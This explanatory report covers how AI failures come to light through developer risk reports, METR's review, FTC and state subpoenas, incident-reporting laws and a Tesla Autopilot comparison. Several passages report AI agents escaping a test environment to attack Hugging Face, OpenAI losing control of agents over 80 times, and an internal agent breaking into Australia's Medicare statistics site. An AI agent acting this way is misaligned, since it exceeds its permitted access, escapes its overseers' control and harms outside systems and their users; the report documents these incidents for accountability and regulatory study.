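AI developers also publish summaries of their safety tests and keep most of the results private. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters because AI that helps build better AI could improve faster than people can make it safe. In the public version, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic added in a private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

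Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, read both the public and private versions of the report. It calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

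METR also made its own assessment, using about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

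This reason is believable, since a competitor would want to know how Anthropic had sped up its research. METR was also free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of Keller's paper had no list of what was missing. But outsiders cannot repeat METR's calculations the way other scientists can repeat those of Le Noury and colleagues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the redactions were necessary to get the assessment published, and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

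METR was measuring the speed of research, and no user had been harmed. Someone investigating a model's dangerous answer would face the same gap between the public summary and the private results, and would lack several things that helped in the drug cases.

Each trial that Vedula and colleagues examined had a protocol written before the results, so they could prove that outcomes had changed. An AI developer can revise its own tests and thresholds at any time. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, includes a section on an updated threshold for automated AI research. Announcing a change is far better than hiding it, but an outsider would still want to know whether the company had seen its results before making the change.

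Drug companies also have to give their trial data to a regulator. The FDA had data on all 20 VIGOR heart attacks years before the subpoena, while METR saw Anthropic's data because Anthropic invited it. But a regulator may still keep the data from the public. According to Kesselheim and Avorn, the FDA withheld safety results on another painkiller, valdecoxib, at the manufacturer's request until the consumer group Public Citizen sued.

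The biggest difference between drugs and AI models is that the models change. Paroxetine is the same chemical today as in 1994, so the 2015 reanalysis was still useful to doctors. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models in November, after Anthropic had released a newer one. A plaintiff who obtains a developer's test results therefore has to show that the tested version was similar enough to the one that gave the harmful answer.

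One advantage of AI tests over drug trials is that an expert can rerun a saved model without hurting anybody, and can add questions the company didn't ask. No ethics board would let researchers repeat Study 329 on a new group of teenagers to settle the argument about suicidal behaviour.

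## Using regulators' powers and mandatory reports

Regulators can demand records from an AI developer before anyone has sued it, and since 2025 a few laws have required developers to report certain failures. But no agency routinely receives developers' test results the way the FDA receives drug trial data.

### Orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection and competition law. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order a company to answer written questions even if it doesn't suspect the company of breaking the law. This lets the agency study a whole industry without bringing a case, as Lennett (2025) explains in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*.

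In September 2025 the FTC sent such orders to seven providers of chatbots that people can use as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they evaluated the safety of their chatbots as companions, limited children's use and warned parents of the risks. The companies had 45 days to reply, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*.

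Loeb & Loeb's law firm summary, *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025), lists the FTC's main questions: how the companies made money from users' engagement, how they developed and approved characters, and how they measured, tested and monitored harm before and after release. The question about measurement is the most useful for studying model failures, because an honest answer would show whether a company counts its chatbot's dangerous replies. A plaintiff could learn this only in discovery, after somebody had been hurt.

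The FTC published its questions, but the companies' answers are largely confidential. The law bars the agency from publishing trade secrets and confidential business information, so its reports usually combine the answers of several companies. No report on the chatbot study seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

A report could take years, judging by an earlier study. In December 2020 the FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and the owner of TikTok. Its staff published their report in September 2024, and it mostly described the companies' practices in 2019 and 2020. Most of the companies had put no restrictions on teenagers' accounts, and some kept users' data indefinitely. But the staff generally wrote of "some" or "most" companies without naming them.

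An FTC study is useful for learning what an industry measures, but it is a poor way to establish what one company's model did. The Meta lawsuits produced much more specific evidence, such as a dated slide showing that teenagers on Instagram saw certain harmful content at 1.5 times the adult rate. A developer could also replace its chatbot several times in the four years before an FTC report came out.

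The FTC is also investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have broken consumer law. It opened the investigation in summer 2026 and may issue formal demands for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which relays reports by CBS and ABC. The agency plans to ask METR for information, which could include Anthropic data missing from METR's published assessment. The public would probably not see that information unless the FTC sued.

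### What other regulators have found out

State attorneys general can also demand records before they sue, as they did with Meta. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He had already announced a formal investigation into an attack on Hugging Face that July. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, running on experimental models, had escaped the company's test environment and attacked the site for about two and a half days.

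California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His lawyers write in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October. The two numbers may not be comparable, because one published case could cover several losses of control, and OpenAI may not have finished reviewing the others. Still, nobody outside the company could have worked out the larger number from its public reports.

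The complaint makes all its allegations on "information and belief", but this one is stronger than most because OpenAI made the admission to the office that is suing it. The exact wording would still matter, because "lost control" could mean that an agent attacked someone's server or only that it opened a web page it was not supposed to reach.

The subpoenas seem to have produced little about what OpenAI's staff knew. According to the complaint, the company sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications", which contain what it had already told other people. If this description is fair, Bonta will have to get staff messages and test results through discovery, like any other plaintiff. His office accuses OpenAI of stonewalling (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*), but no court has ruled on that accusation.

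Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can require companies to report on specific risks, and it publishes some of their answers, naming the company. In March 2025 it published Google's figures for the AI model Gemini. Between April 2023 and February 2024, Google received 258 user reports of suspected AI-generated terrorist or violent extremist material made with Gemini, and 86 of suspected AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

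These are totals for a named product over a fixed period, which the FTC's social media report generally did not provide. But they are counts of complaints, and Google did not establish how many were correct. Most people who make such material with Gemini are also unlikely to report themselves. In October 2025 eSafety sent notices to four companies that run companion chatbots, including Character Technologies.

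Regulators can also test a chatbot themselves. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. When the authority's staff tried the app, it asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. It did not block users who said they were children, and some of its replies were unsuitable for them.

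*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025, partly over inadequate age checks. The authority found that the checks Luka had added since 2023 still had faults.

Italy's tests are good evidence that Replika could fail in these ways, because the officials did not have to rely on the company's account. A few trials can't show how often Replika gave a child an unsuitable reply. Much of the decision deals with privacy notices and the legal basis for using people's data, and those parts contain little evidence of how the chatbot behaved.

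### Laws that require a report

A regulator's inquiry starts when an official decides to ask. A mandatory report starts with the company, so it could reach the authorities before they know there is anything to ask about. Four sets of rules matter most for AI developers:

- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, covers companies that train the largest models.
- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE, covers much the same companies.
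- Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or education.
- The EU code of practice covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act already obliges the providers of these models to report serious incidents. The code fills in the details.

| | SB 53 | RAISE | Article 73 | Code of practice |
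|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Large developers of such models | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories with systemic-risk models |
| **Trigger** | Death or injury after loss of control or tampering with the model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some kinds of deception by a model | Largely as in California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; disrupted critical infrastructure; violated fundamental rights | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
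| **Deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| **To whom** | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York State | The national market surveillance authority | The EU's AI Office |
| **What the public sees** | An anonymised annual summary | An annual report by a state office | No routine publication of reports | No routine publication of reports |
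| **In force** | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | In practice, probably from 2 December 2027 | Duty to report since 2 August 2025 |

The deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, not from when it happens, so a company that takes two months to notice a failure can still report it on time. Some summaries get this wrong, including the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, which gives 15 days from the incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* correctly gives 15 days from its discovery.

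Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, in a narrower version than legislators had passed that June. Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), which an AI model wrote, reports that she signed further amendments on 27 March 2026. The reporting deadline is still 72 hours.

The EU originally planned to apply Article 73, the AI Act's rule on incident reporting, from August 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page on incident reporting gives that date. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 73 is in a different chapter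 from the postponed rules, so it may formally apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed, so companies probably have nothing to report under it yet.

Even a prompt report may contain little. SB 53 requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't require the activity logs, system details or tool records that Ezell and colleagues consider necessary to explain an agent's failure. The EU's draft template for Article 73 is more extensive, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

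Nobody outside these authorities can yet tell how many reports companies have filed. The EU's AI Office does not seem to have published a count. California's emergency office must send its first annual summary to the legislature by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That summary will be anonymous and combine incidents, so it may give the number of reports without revealing which company had which failure.

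### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website where the public can look up statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare site. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no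 evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company waited another 29 days to tell Services Australia. On 10 September it emailed an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff there noticed the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

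Australia was therefore responsible for some of the delay. But the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the government also disclosed that three other government systems might have been compromised.

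The table applies each reporting rule to the breach. The last column assumes that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August. OpenAI may have discovered it earlier, in which case the deadlines would also be earlier.

| Rule | Did it require a report? | Deadline if it had |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not: nobody was hurt and the damage was small | 27 August |
| RAISE | No: it was not yet in force | 15 August |
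| Article 73 | No: a research agent is not a high-risk system, and the site was outside the EU | 27 August |
| Code of practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August |

SB 53 applies mainly when someone dies or is injured, or when a catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state decided even the much larger attack on Hugging Face fell short of the reporting threshold. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

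The code of practice is the only one of the four that might have applied. OpenAI has signed the code, which lists cyberattacks among the breaches to report. But the AI Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market, and the agent ran on an internal model. The victim was also in Australia. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the code did not cover the breach, and there is no public sign of whether the AI Office would agree.

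Every hypothetical deadline falls at least two weeks before OpenAI's email. But under any of these rules, the company would have reported to officials in the United States or the EU, and none of the rules requires it to tell the victim. Data-breach laws usually don't help either, because they require the organisation that lost the data to report the breach, and Services Australia had not noticed the break-in.

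The detailed timeline is public because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents and the government tabled them in parliament on 23 November. The documents show when officials learned of the breach, but they contain only what OpenAI chose to tell those officials. An investigator would need OpenAI's internal messages to find out exactly when its security team discovered the breach and who then decided to wait.

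If OpenAI searched two billion runs and all 80 losses of control in its review came from those runs, the rate would be 1 in 25 million. The true rate could be much higher, because OpenAI can count only the failures it recognises. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face.

### Who decides what is reportable

The developer decides whether a failure meets the legal definition. Under SB 53, it must explain why an incident qualifies, but it doesn't have to file an explanation when it decides that one doesn't. If California's first summary lists no incidents, this could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies missed serious incidents, or that their lawyers read the definition narrowly. US crash-reporting orders for driver-assistance systems give makers less discretion, because they must report certain crashes whether or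 not the system was to blame.

Companies also worry that a report will be used against them in court. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident does not amount to admitting wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But a plaintiff could use a report to show when the company knew of a failure. California's penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a leading developer. The EU's can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

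SB 53 provides two checks on the developer's judgement. It bars retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks, and it lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the emergency office. Hugging Face could have reported the July attack itself, although the office would presumably have found it below the threshold. An employee who knows about a hidden failure is more useful than an outsider, because outsiders usually don't know which company's agent visited their website.

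A regulator can ask about incidents even if they don't meet a law's reporting threshold. Bonta's office learned of more than 80 losses of control by asking OpenAI, whether or not any of them met SB 53's threshold. The FTC could ask every major developer how many conversations it handled in a month and how many of those its safety filters flagged. No family could get the same figures from every company, because a lawsuit can demand evidence only from the companies it names and a few outsiders.

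But to ask good questions, regulators need people who know what records an AI company keeps. California sends the reports to its emergency office, which is better known for handling fires and earthquakes. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, treats how to sort incoming incident reports as one of the main choices the state still has to make. One of its writers has since joined the emergency office, and another has joined Anthropic. An adviser to the project now works at OpenAI. The field is so small that experts move easily between regulators and companies, and the companies can usually pay more.

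Inquiries also depend on politics. When the FTC announced its chatbot study, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called protecting children online a top priority and added, "so is fostering innovation". Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by October 2026 the big developers were preparing to follow a self-regulatory safety framework set out by President Trump. A future FTC chairman could drop the current investigation without publishing its findings. A plaintiff with a good case has more reason to continue, but may settle if the company offers enough money.

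Political pressure narrowed California's reporting duty and may now widen it. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. This requirement could arguably have covered the Hugging Face attack, and Wiener says the veto was a mistake, according to Pho.

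After the attack, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards on 18 November.

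Until the definitions change, investigators should not expect much from the reports companies have filed. Companies' internal discussions about whether to file may be more revealing. A developer that takes SB 53 seriously has to review each possible incident and decide whether it qualifies, and it may well keep a list of the ones it rejected. A plaintiff can request that list in discovery, and a regulator can request it without a lawsuit.

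## Comparing all the channels on one system: Tesla's Autopilot

Drivers have used Tesla's Autopilot on public roads since 2015, and evidence of its failures has come out through every channel described so far. Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It uses machine-learning software to recognise lanes, vehicles and people in camera images. The driver must keep watching the road and be ready to steer or brake, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) calls Autopilot a Level 2 system. Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also handles city streets, is Level 2 as well, so its driver has the same duty. Some counts of Autopilot crashes include FSD crashes.

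### Tesla's own safety figures

Tesla's Vehicle Safety Report for the third quarter of 2025 reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 993,000 miles driven without it. Tesla compared these with a US average of one crash for every 702,000 miles. It counts a crash if an airbag or similar restraint went off, and attributes the crash to Autopilot if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact.

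Autopilot's ninefold safety advantage over the average American driver in these figures may come mostly from counting different kinds of crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) notes that airbags go off in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police record. If the national average covers all police-recorded crashes, Americans have an airbag crash about once every 3.9 million miles (702,000 divided by 0.18), and Autopilot's advantage shrinks to a factor of about 1.6. This estimate is rough, because Tesla also counts crashes that set off only a seat-belt tensioner, and drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer.

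Tesla also misses some crashes. A car can send Tesla a crash report only if it has a mobile signal and an intact antenna, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes for which Tesla had received no such report. Even so, Tesla's figures are the only ones here with a denominator.

### Crashes collected from the news

In October 2024, Wikipedia's volunteer editors listed 51 reported deaths worldwide in crashes involving Autopilot, and investigators or expert witnesses had confirmed the system's involvement in 44 of them. The AI Incident Database is less useful for counting because it groups a collection of Autopilot crashes into a single entry, Incident 20.

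Journalists also search government records for crashes that drew little attention. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three deadly US crashes from redacted filings to NHTSA.

The first reports of a crash can be misleading. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that a driver-assistance system had been on. Tesla's head of self-driving replied that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The following month, the National Transportation Safety Board confirmed that the driver had overridden the system (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Both accounts can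 be true, because a driver can override the system's speed while it is on, so anyone counting crashes has to decide whether to include this one.

### Reports under the Standing General Order

Since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The maker of a Level 2 system must file a report if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash had one of these results:

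- someone died
- someone went to hospital for treatment
- an airbag went off
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car

The company has to file the report within five days of learning of the crash, even if it learns of it from a news story or a lawsuit. It has to report even if it hasn't checked the facts or disagrees with them. Fines can reach about $139 million for a related series of violations.

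NHTSA collected reports of 510 Tesla crashes this way between August 2022 and August 2023. Later totals aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 amendment narrowed the order. Since 16 June 2025, the maker of a Level 2 system no longer has to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing, so a drop in reports after that date could come from the new rules.

The public can download the reports, but they have gaps because carmakers may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was somewhere the system was designed to work, and the narrative of what happened. An outsider trying to work out the cause of a crash would want these fields most. Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that the narrative can be valuable to safety researchers and the public.

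NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against using the data to compare carmakers. The data doesn't include the number of cars or the miles they drive. A carmaker whose cars automatically send crash data will also know about more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so better monitoring can make a carmaker look more dangerous.

Some of Tesla's reports arrived months after the crash. NHTSA began an audit in August 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla blamed the delays on a data collection problem, which it told the agency it had fixed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 120 reports with possible delays. It also asks about crashes that customers allegedly described to Tesla but that the company may never have reported.

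### The defect investigation and what followed

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after Teslas hit emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone alleged that Autopilot was on. For 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022, investigators studied video, data logs and the cars' event data recorders, which store speed, braking and other details. The other 510 were reported under the Standing General Order, and for many of them investigators relied on Tesla's descriptions.

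| How NHTSA classified the crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver seems to have switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| FSD was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded: too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Excluded: another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
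| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The 13 fatal crashes in the first row killed 14 people. To see whether an attentive driver could have avoided such crashes, investigators measured how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where they could measure this, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. In about four-fifths of the 135 crashes with usable records of the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

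NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Drivers had crashed even while meeting Tesla's requirements for showing attention. The agency also compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers' attention with a system that people could use in many places.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings and controls through a software update. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but conceded in its recall filing that the existing controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". By January 2026 Tesla had updated nearly 99 percent of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

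Installing the update doesn't prove that it works. NHTSA opened a second investigation, into whether the recall had solved the problem, on the day it closed the first. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and notes that drivers had to opt in to part of it and could easily switch that part off.

A separate investigation concerns FSD in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. The fatal crash was in November 2023, but Tesla didn't report it until 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began work on an update to the software that detects poor camera visibility. The timing suggests that its engineers saw something to fix, though it doesn't show when they first knew of the problem. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data labelling had kept it from identifying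 all such crashes consistently, and the agency thinks some went unreported as a result.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA demands two things missing from the crash reports: the miles driven each month in each mode since July 2024, and everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The mileage would provide a denominator for crash rates. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, so the document could show that staff had doubts about relying on cameras alone, though its title isn't enough to establish that.

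### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe with a young couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

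Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla and asked for the car's record of the crash. Tesla said it didn't have the data. The *Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs then hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovered the data from a chip in the car's Autopilot computer. The car had also sent the record to Tesla shortly after the crash, and Tesla later acknowledged that the record had been on its servers all along. Tesla's lawyer said the company had been clumsy and hadn't realised it had the data, but denied that it had hidden anything.

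According to the plaintiffs, the data showed that the car had detected the parked Tahoe and a pedestrian, but that Autopilot had given no urgent warning to take over. Tesla's main defence was that McGee had kept a foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The data helped to establish what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide how much of the blame was Tesla's.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. If Tesla had accepted it, the recovered data might well have stayed private.

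Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages. A business coalition argued that the verdict would wrongly require carmakers to add features that aren't standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending.

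Most such cases don't produce a verdict. In September 2026 Tesla confidentially settled a suit over the 2023 death of a driver whose Model S hit a parked fire engine. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) describes settling before trial as Tesla's usual practice, though the company also won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023. The verdicts are therefore a poor sample of both the lawsuits and the crashes.

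### The results side by side

| | Tesla's figures | News and databases | Standing General Order | Defect investigation | *Benavides* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Totals only | Individual crashes, with Autopilot's role often unconfirmed | Individual crashes, as the maker reports them | 956 alleged cases checked, with varying evidence | One crash, in detail |
| How often? | A rate per mile | A count of known cases | A count without mileage | A count without a reliable rate | No evidence |
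| Why? | No evidence | Early accounts, sometimes wrong | Little, if the narrative is redacted | Weak checks on drivers' attention | Jury blamed driver and Tesla |
| What did Tesla know? | The crashes it counted | Mostly its public statements | That it had notice of each crash | What it conceded in the recall filing | Its servers held the crash data |
| How long did it take? | Published by quarter | Often days | Five days from notice, but some reports came months late | 2 years 8 months | 6 years 3 months to a verdict |
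| What did it miss? | Minor crashes and lost signals | Crashes nobody covered | Crashes unknown to the maker, and minor ones | Crashes that never reached NHTSA | All other crashes |

The defect investigation produced the best evidence of a pattern and its cause. It depended on the other channels, because more than half of the crashes it examined came from mandatory reports. *Benavides* took more than twice as long and covered a single crash, but it revealed data that Tesla had said it didn't have.

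### Why the counts disagree

NHTSA's count of 14 deaths and Wikipedia's count of 51 can both be correct, because NHTSA's covers one type of US crash up to August 2023, while Wikipedia's covers reported deaths worldwide up to October 2024. NHTSA's special crash investigations give a third count of about two dozen deaths since 2016. That count covers only the crashes the agency chose to examine this way, and it includes cases in which the agency only suspected that a driver-assistance system was on.

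The time windows also differ. Tesla counts a crash if Autopilot was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. The window is 30 seconds in the Standing General Order and 15 seconds in NHTSA's questions about FSD. If a driver switches off Autopilot ten seconds before a crash that sets off an airbag, the crash belongs in the federal data but not in Tesla's Autopilot total. A longer window includes crashes in which the driver took over too late to recover, but also some that had nothing to do with the system.

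A carmaker must report a crash under the order even if another driver caused it. The figure of 956 crashes overstates how many Autopilot caused, because it includes 165 that NHTSA excluded from its analysis as caused by another driver and 81 in which the system was irrelevant or not fully on.

When two crash counts agree, they may share a source. Journalists find crashes in NHTSA's data, and carmakers must report crashes they learn about from journalists. An investigator should match individual crashes by date, place and vehicle before treating one list as confirmation of another.

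### What is different about chatbots

A crash leaves a wreck, a police report and usually a vehicle recorder. The Benavides family could recover the missing data because the car still held a copy. If a chatbot's developer deletes a conversation log, a family may have no other copy.

Police attend a fatal crash whether or not anyone suspects the software, but after a suicide, nobody may think to check whether a chatbot was involved. An airbag deploying is also a clear trigger for a report. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a safety classifier's flag, but the developer decides what the classifier looks for and how sensitive it is.

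Cause is also harder to establish. NHTSA could ask whether an attentive driver would have seen a truck in time to brake. There is no similar test for which of ChatGPT's replies to Adam Raine made the difference, and a 30-second window would make no sense because their conversations went on for months.

But conversations should be easier to count than crashes. A crash can go uncounted if the Tesla loses its signal or its antenna breaks, but every message to ChatGPT has to reach OpenAI's computers before the user gets an answer.

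## Estimating how often a failure happens

The cases in incident databases and lawsuits can't give a failure rate without a count of how much each model was used, and comparing companies by their number of incidents can mislead. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies told investors, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample except Alphabet, but OpenAI also runs one of the most widely used chatbots. Suppose a chatbot with 500 million users appears in 100 incidents and another with 5 million users appears in 10. The smaller chatbot has ten times as many incidents per user. Even this comparison assumes that people report the same share of each chatbot's failures, which is doubtful because incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

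### Different failures reach the courts and the news

In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) compared the failures that reach US federal courts with those in the AI Incident Database. They searched a government website for court opinions (judges' written explanations of their rulings) that mentioned artificial intelligence in the first ten pages. After their last search, on 25 April 2026, they had 727 opinions. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central, leaving 559.

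The team developed its categories by reading batches of ten opinions, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the rest. Two people checked 50 of the model's labels by hand. Agreement on the topic of the dispute was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One person then matched the court categories to the risk labels in a copy of the AI Incident Database from 16 March 2026.

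| Type of incident | Share of incidents | Closest court category | Share of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System safety, failures and limitations | 26.4% | No clear match | – |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 19.5% | Spread over several | – |
| Discrimination and unequal performance | 14.9% | Justice and equity | 4.7% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 8.5% | No clear match | – |
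| Privacy and security | 7.7% | Data protection | 9.2% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 0.2% | Intellectual property | 28.8% |

Yu and Hutson suggest that discrimination shows up less in court cases because US law often requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when software made the decision. People also usually can't sue over a near miss.

The incident labels describe what went wrong, while the court categories describe the kind of law the plaintiff relied on, so the first row doesn't mean that courts ignore system failures. One lawsuit in the "harmful conduct" category concerns a machine-learning model at Uber that flagged a ride as high-risk for sexual assault. Nobody changed the driver or warned the passenger, and the assault took place. An incident editor could reasonably label that a system failure.

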